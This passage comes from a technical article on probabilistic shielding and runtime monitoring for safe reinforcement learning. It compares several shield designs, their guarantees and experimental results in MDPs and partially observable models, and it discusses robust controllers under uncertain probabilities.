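| Small drone model, timid | 0.2 | 0.014 | 55% | 0.014, about 100% | 0.009, 81% |
| Small drone model, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0.000, 72% |
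| Large drone model, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% |

For the greedy power-management agent, the additive δ-shield had almost no effect, and the risk remained almost ten times the threshold. The online shield kept the risk just below 0.05 and allowed more choices than the classical shield. In the corridor, the additive shield was as strict as the classical one, while the online shield allowed ten times as many choices and used the whole permitted risk.

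The last three rows are less favourable to the new shields. The additive shield stayed within the threshold in all three and allowed clearly more choices, but it does not guarantee staying within the threshold. In the small drone model with the same threshold, it let the greedy agent exceed 0.2. The timid agent needed no shield, yet the online shield blocked about a fifth of its choices because the calculation has to cover every policy the agent might be following.

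Another weakness is that permissions apply to exact histories, which the random agent rarely repeats. Heck and colleagues also built shields that ignore the history and grant each permission for a whole state. In this case, the shield without memory allowed 81% of the choices at a risk of 0.027. Elsewhere it was often much stricter. In the corridor example from the table, it allowed only 2%, compared with 20% for an offline shield with memory.

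With the timid power-management agent, the online shield's figure was slightly lower than the classical one's, at 97.9% against 98.1%. The difference is probably due to the measurement. Heck and colleagues estimated the online figures by simulation, and when they simulated the pessimistic shield, which can never be stricter than the classical one, they also got 97.9%.

The two simpler shields did not do well in practice. The pessimistic shield allowed about as much as the classical one in every case. The optimistic shield often exceeded the risk threshold. In the large drone model, for example, the greedy agent had a risk of 0.586 when the limit was 0.2.

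The shields needed manageable amounts of data and computation. The offline shields used a million recorded steps, but most were close to their final permissiveness after 40,000. The online shield handled at least 700 choices per second, compared with more than 2,000 for the classical shield, and needed less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. Long episodes slow it down considerably. In the small drone model, it handled 2,200 choices per second with 10-step episodes but only about 300 with 200-step episodes.

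All these guarantees assume that the MDP is fully known. Heck and colleagues expect that the method can also work with a reduced model that contains only what matters for safety, like the Pac-Man model without dots, but they have not yet established which guarantees would still hold.

### Letting the agent divide the risk

A group at Imperial College London had found a different way around the problem a year earlier. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number to each state, called the safety level. It is the highest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent may still incur from there, and it starts at the safety threshold. Whenever the agent acts, it also has to declare a safety level for every state that might come next. The shield enforces two rules:

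- The average of the declared levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current level.
- No declared level may be lower than the minimal risk of its state.

The safety guarantee follows from these rules. A bad state always has a level of 1, and the average level never rises from one step to the next, so the probability of ending up in a bad state cannot exceed the level at the start.

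In the three-state example, the agent starts with a level of 0.2. If it takes the first risky action, the bad state accounts for 0.1 of this, so the second state's level can be at most 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The shield then blocks the second risky action, which requires a level of at least 0.19. An agent that starts with the careful action can keep its level of 0.2 and take the risky action afterwards.

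In the coin-flip example, the agent has to divide its risk between the two rooms before the coin lands. It can declare any pair of levels that averages at most 0.5, such as 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. Every safe policy remains possible, because the agent can always declare the levels that match what it intends to do. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that the best policy under their shield is also the best safe policy in the original MDP if the minimal risks are exact. If the risks are close upper bounds, the reward is close to the best possible, as long as some policy stays strictly below the threshold.

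This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, which is about shields that work with any agent and receive only its choices in the states it visits. The Imperial College shield also receives a commitment about the states the agent might have visited instead, which is information that the shields in the theorem lack. However, the agent has to learn how to set the levels, so an engineer cannot attach this shield to an ordinary agent that has finished training. The additional states and actions can also slow down learning.

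Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method with a standard learning algorithm, PPO, on a media-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with one ghost. The permitted risks ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within these limits throughout training and came close to the highest possible reward in all four grid worlds. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly in two grid worlds where the shortest route crossed lava.

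They also compared it with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two common methods that build the safety constraint into training without a shield. Both seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every task. The very low risk limits may partly explain this. When the researchers raised the permitted risk to 0.5, CPO found the optimal policy in the streaming task and the simplest grid world, though far more slowly than the shielded agent.

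The Imperial College method also requires known transition probabilities, but only for the part of the model that affects safety. For Pac-Man, the researchers left out the coins and still had more than 100,000 states. They computed the minimal risks with an algorithm that provides upper bounds. The usual iteration approaches the true values from below, so it can underestimate a risk, which would invalidate the guarantee.

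## Shielding when the state is hidden or the model is uncertain

Every shield described so far depends on knowing the agent's current state. A robot with limited sight may not know its state, because several states can look the same. The standard model for this is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state.

An agent that knows the model can still narrow down which state it is in. Its belief gives the probability of each state, given its past actions and observations. The belief support is the set of states with nonzero probability, meaning the states the agent might be in. Updating the support requires no probabilities. The new support consists of the states that the last action could have led to from the old support and that match the new observation.

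### An action that is safe in one state and fatal in another

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses a small maze as an example. Cells 1 to 5 form a corridor from west to east. Passages lead south from cells 1, 3 and 5, through cells 6, 7 and 8, to dead ends in cells 9, 10 and 11. Cell 10 is the goal, and cells 9 and 11 are bad states. The agent sees only which neighbouring cells are open, so cells 6, 7 and 8 look identical.

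Suppose the agent starts in one of these three cells. Going south is fatal from cells 6 and 8, so the shield blocks it and allows north, which is safe from all three. The agent then arrives in cell 1, 3 or 5. These cells look different from one another, so its observation now identifies which one it is in. If it is in cell 3, it can return south to cell 7, and this time the shield allows it to continue south to the goal. The observation in cell 7 is the same as before, but the support is now {7} instead of {6, 7, 8}.

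At the start, the shield would block south even if the agent were 99.9% certain to be in cell 7. The almost-sure specification requires the agent to reach the goal with probability one and a bad state with probability zero, so any chance of being in cell 6 or 8 rules out going south. Whether a suitable policy exists therefore depends only on the belief's support. This would not be true if the specification allowed, say, a 1% chance of reaching a bad state.

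### Finding the winning region

A support is winning if some policy meets the specification from it. Winning supports are hard to find because there can be so many supports to check. One test model has only 816 states but almost 10²⁶ supports. Junges and colleagues first tried building an MDP whose states are the supports and analysing it with Storm, but this worked for only three of their twelve models within 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory.

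Their faster method works backwards from the goal and searches for simple policies, which choose actions from the current observation alone:

1. Start with the supports that contain only goal states.
2. Ask an SMT solver for a simple policy that leads from some new support to the goal without any risk of reaching a bad state.
3. Add the supports from which this policy works to the winning region.
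4. Search again, but let the next policy end in any support already in the region. From there the agent can follow the policy found earlier.
5. Stop when the solver finds nothing new.

In the maze, a simple policy can go from cells 1 and 5 along the corridor and then south through cell 7. Cells 6 and 8 look the same as cell 7, so the policy would also go south there, which would be fatal. A later round solves this by going north first from those cells and then switching to the earlier policy.

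The solver assigns each state a number to make sure that a policy can reach the goal. At least one of the policy's possible moves must lead to a state with a lower number, unless the policy switches to an earlier policy.

The method finished on all twelve models, in at most 753 seconds. An older method by Chatterjee and colleagues must be given the amount of memory and the path length in advance. It found a policy for only four of the models with one fixed setting for both. The new method may miss winning supports, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but not unsafe. Junges and colleagues report that it missed none in their tests, although the exact method finished on only three models.

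### Why the agent may never arrive

The shield allows an action only if every support it could lead to is in the winning region. This keeps the agent away from bad states and also from dead ends, where it would be safe but could no longer reach the goal.

The agent may still never reach the goal. In the maze, it could walk back and forth between cells 3 and 7 forever, since the goal remains reachable after each move. Junges and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is fair, meaning that if it keeps returning to the same support, it keeps taking every allowed action there. They proved that a fair agent with this shield reaches the goal with probability one.

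Many agents meet this condition during training because they give every allowed action some chance of being chosen, but an agent that always takes its highest-rated action after training may not. The theorem also gives no limit on how long a fair agent might take.

Without an assumption about the agent, the shield would have to force it towards the goal at some point. Könighofer and colleagues point out that it is hard to say when. The agent might have gone there by itself a little later, making the intervention unnecessary.

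### Tests with deep reinforcement learning

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined this shield with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to choose actions. Junges was one of the four authors. They used six grid worlds:

- **Refuel:** a rover crosses the grid with limited energy and noisy information about its position.
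- **Obstacle:** the agent looks for an exit and can only tell whether it is at a trap or at the exit.
- **Avoid and Evade:** the agent has to reach a goal without meeting moving robots.
- **Intercept:** the agent has to catch a robot before it escapes.
- **Rocks:** the agent collects valuable rocks and has to leave dangerous ones alone.

They tested five learning algorithms: REINFORCE, DQN, DDQN, PPO and a version of SAC. The table shows the safety violations for REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six worlds. An episode can have at most one violation.

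| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theory, but the result in the last row does not. When Carr and colleagues gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield, the agent learned to do without it almost completely and earned about as much reward as the agent that kept it. Some violations remained, so fading out the shield is reasonable only where an occasional violation is acceptable.

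The shield also sped up learning, most clearly in worlds where the agent rarely receives any reward. In Obstacle, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it had far more successful episodes to learn from.

In Evade, the shield made little difference. A random agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it, so rewards remained rare. The shield also seldom restricted the agent, and the collisions it prevented were very unlikely anyway. DQN and DDQN had trouble finding the best policy even with a shield.

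A shield has to track the support, the set of states the agent might be in, so Carr and colleagues also tested whether giving the agent the support would be enough without a shield. It helped the agent learn, but less than the shield did, and it did not prevent violations, because the agent still had to find out which actions were dangerous in those states. The shield and the support worked well together. In Obstacle, the shielded agent needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn the task from observations alone, and far fewer when it also received the support.

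These shields need only part of the model, as Carr and colleagues prove in two theorems. If the shield has to keep the goal reachable, its model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible in the real environment, but the probabilities and rewards can be unknown. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the model may also contain transitions that never happen. These extra transitions can make the shield too strict, but they cannot make it miss a danger. They could do harm when the goal must stay reachable, because the only route to the goal in the model might depend on a transition that does not exist in the environment.

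### Estimating risk while the system runs

A monitor estimates the current risk but does not choose or block actions. Sometimes its warning is enough, because the system can fall back on a prepared response such as stopping the car. Junges's page *Runtime Assurance and Enforcement* lists broken sensors, software errors and conditions outside the intended range as situations where a monitor can help.

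*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. A camera system reports the vehicle's position with some error. The designers know how often the camera is wrong but have no probabilities for the vehicle's decisions. The monitor has to compute the highest risk consistent with the reports so far.

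The usual approach is filtering, which updates an estimate of the hidden state after every observation. The monitor could keep a single belief if everything in the model happened with known probabilities, or a single set of possible states if nothing did. When the model contains both chance and unknown choices, each way of making those choices can lead to a different belief, so the monitor has to track a set of beliefs.

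The monitor can ignore the many beliefs in this set that are mixtures of others, because the highest risk always occurs at an extreme belief, meaning one that is not a mixture. But there can still be too many extreme beliefs to track. Junges and colleagues constructed models with 2n + 1 states and 2ⁿ extreme beliefs, so a model with 41 states can have more than a million.

Discarding the less dangerous beliefs does not solve the problem, because later observations may make one of them the most dangerous. Rounding small probabilities to zero can also fail. In one example, the monitor removes a state whose probability is 1/4, and the next observation is possible only from that state. The monitor then treats an observation that has just occurred as impossible.

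The problem becomes tractable if the monitor starts from the complete sequence of observations and computes only the highest risk. It makes a copy of the model for each time step and sends every run that contradicts an observation back to the start. Suppose that, for one way of making the unknown choices, a run has probability 0.1 of matching the observations and crashing, 0.3 of matching them and ending safely, and 0.6 of contradicting them. Restarting the contradictory runs until one matches gives a crash probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, which is the risk given the observations. A model checker can then find the choices that maximize this risk.

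The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of observations. But its memory use also grows with every observation, so long missions can require a lot of memory. Filtering remained competitive in some of the tests.

### Controllers as unknown probabilities

A shield leaves most decisions to the agent, but for some tasks, computing the whole policy in advance is more practical. In a POMDP, the best policy may need unlimited memory, so engineers often look for a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory states.

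*Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) shows how to turn this search into parameter synthesis, the subject of Junges's thesis. Parameter synthesis is the task of finding values for a model's unknown probabilities, such as p and 1 − p, that give the model a desired property.

For example, a controller may start in the first of two rooms that look the same. It must go left to reach the second room, then right to reach the goal, and a wrong turn in either room leads to a bad state. A controller without memory must go left with the same probability p in both rooms, so it reaches the goal with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If a success probability of 0.2 is enough, any p between 0.28 and 0.72 will do. Junges and colleagues call such a set of acceptable controllers permissive, because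 a small change to the controller within the set cannot violate the specification.

With two memory states, the controller can reach the goal with certainty by going left, switching to the second memory state and then going right.

The general translation makes one copy of each state for every memory state. Each transition combines three probabilities: that the controller picks the action, that the environment makes the move, and that the controller switches to a particular memory state. In one example, the environment's probability is 0.6 and the other two are unknown, so the transition has probability p · 0.6 · q. States with the same observation share unknowns because the controller cannot tell them apart.

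Junges and colleagues also proved that a translation exists in the other direction for an important class of models, so neither problem is easier in theory. Even finding a controller without memory is NP-hard. In practice, researchers can now use existing parameter synthesis tools to search for controllers. In the experiments, a small amount of memory was often enough, and the results were comparable to those of established POMDP solvers. However, a controller with three memory states may work even when none with two does.

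Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) later developed the first framework that finds these controllers by inductive synthesis, in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

In the two-room example, the designer chooses p, but the environment determines other probabilities, which the designer may know only to within a range. A robust controller must meet its specification for every value in that range. Junges and five co-authors addressed this problem in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2021).

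What an agent can guarantee depends on what the unknown probability is allowed to depend on. Suppose a gate opens on the left with probability q and on the right otherwise, and the agent must choose the correct side knowing only that q lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Always going left guarantees a success probability of only 0.3, while tossing a fair coin gives 0.5 whatever q is. But if q may depend on the side the agent has just chosen, the coin no longer helps, and the guarantee falls back to 0.3. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024), Junges, Eline Bovy, Marnix Suilen and Nils Jansen gave such problems a precise meaning by describing them as games.

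In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier Imperial College shield for fully visible states. In the earlier shield, the agent divides its permitted risk among the possible next states. The new shield does this using the worst probabilities in the given sets. They proved that every policy it allows is safe for all probabilities in these sets. Under some further conditions, the best policy it allows also earns as much reward as any policy that is safe for all of them.

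### Errors in the model

As with the classical shield, all these guarantees hold only for the model, so they do not cover a misclassified object or a danger that the model leaves out. Könighofer and colleagues list obtaining a reliable model as an open problem.

A POMDP can include sensor errors, but the shield accounts only for those the designers thought of. Suppose the agent in the maze goes north from cell 6 to cell 1, and its sensor mistakes cell 1 for cell 3. If the model does not allow for this error, the support becomes {3}. The shield's decisions are then all correct according to the model, but they allow the agent to go south, supposedly into cell 7, and then south again into the bad state.

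If the designers had included this error, the support would have been {1, 3}, and the shield would have blocked the second move south. The agent could have found out where it was by walking two cells east to cell 3 or cell 5, which look different.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer a partial remedy for wrong probabilities. They sample each action in each state many times and compute an interval for every transition probability. If an outcome never occurs in 100 samples, a standard 95% interval for its probability extends up to 3.6%. If it never occurs in 10,000 samples, the interval extends only to about 0.04%. The researchers choose the intervals so that, with at least 95% confidence, all of them contain the true values, and they build the robust shield from these intervals. The safety guarantee holds with the same confidence.

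The method requires a simulator in which researchers can try every action in every state that matters for safety. They must also know either which transitions exist or the smallest probability an existing transition can have, because samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. If the simulator leaves out a danger, the samples will not reveal it.

They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the researchers could construct them. With few samples, the agents earned less reward, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the intervals were too wide for any shield to exist. With more samples, the agents earned almost as much reward as they did with a shield built from the true probabilities. Agents using a shield based on estimates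 without intervals often earned good rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when samples were scarce. Each safety measurement used only 15 test episodes per run, too few to detect small risks reliably, so the proof is the main evidence for the robust shield's safety.

Without such a simulator, the agent has to collect the data while acting. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) updates the shield as the agent explores, assuming that the possible transitions are known. Suppose the data so far put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, which is safer but may prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would show the action to be acceptable. An optimistic shield uses the 10% estimate and allows the action, so the agent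 learns more about it but may exceed the limit.
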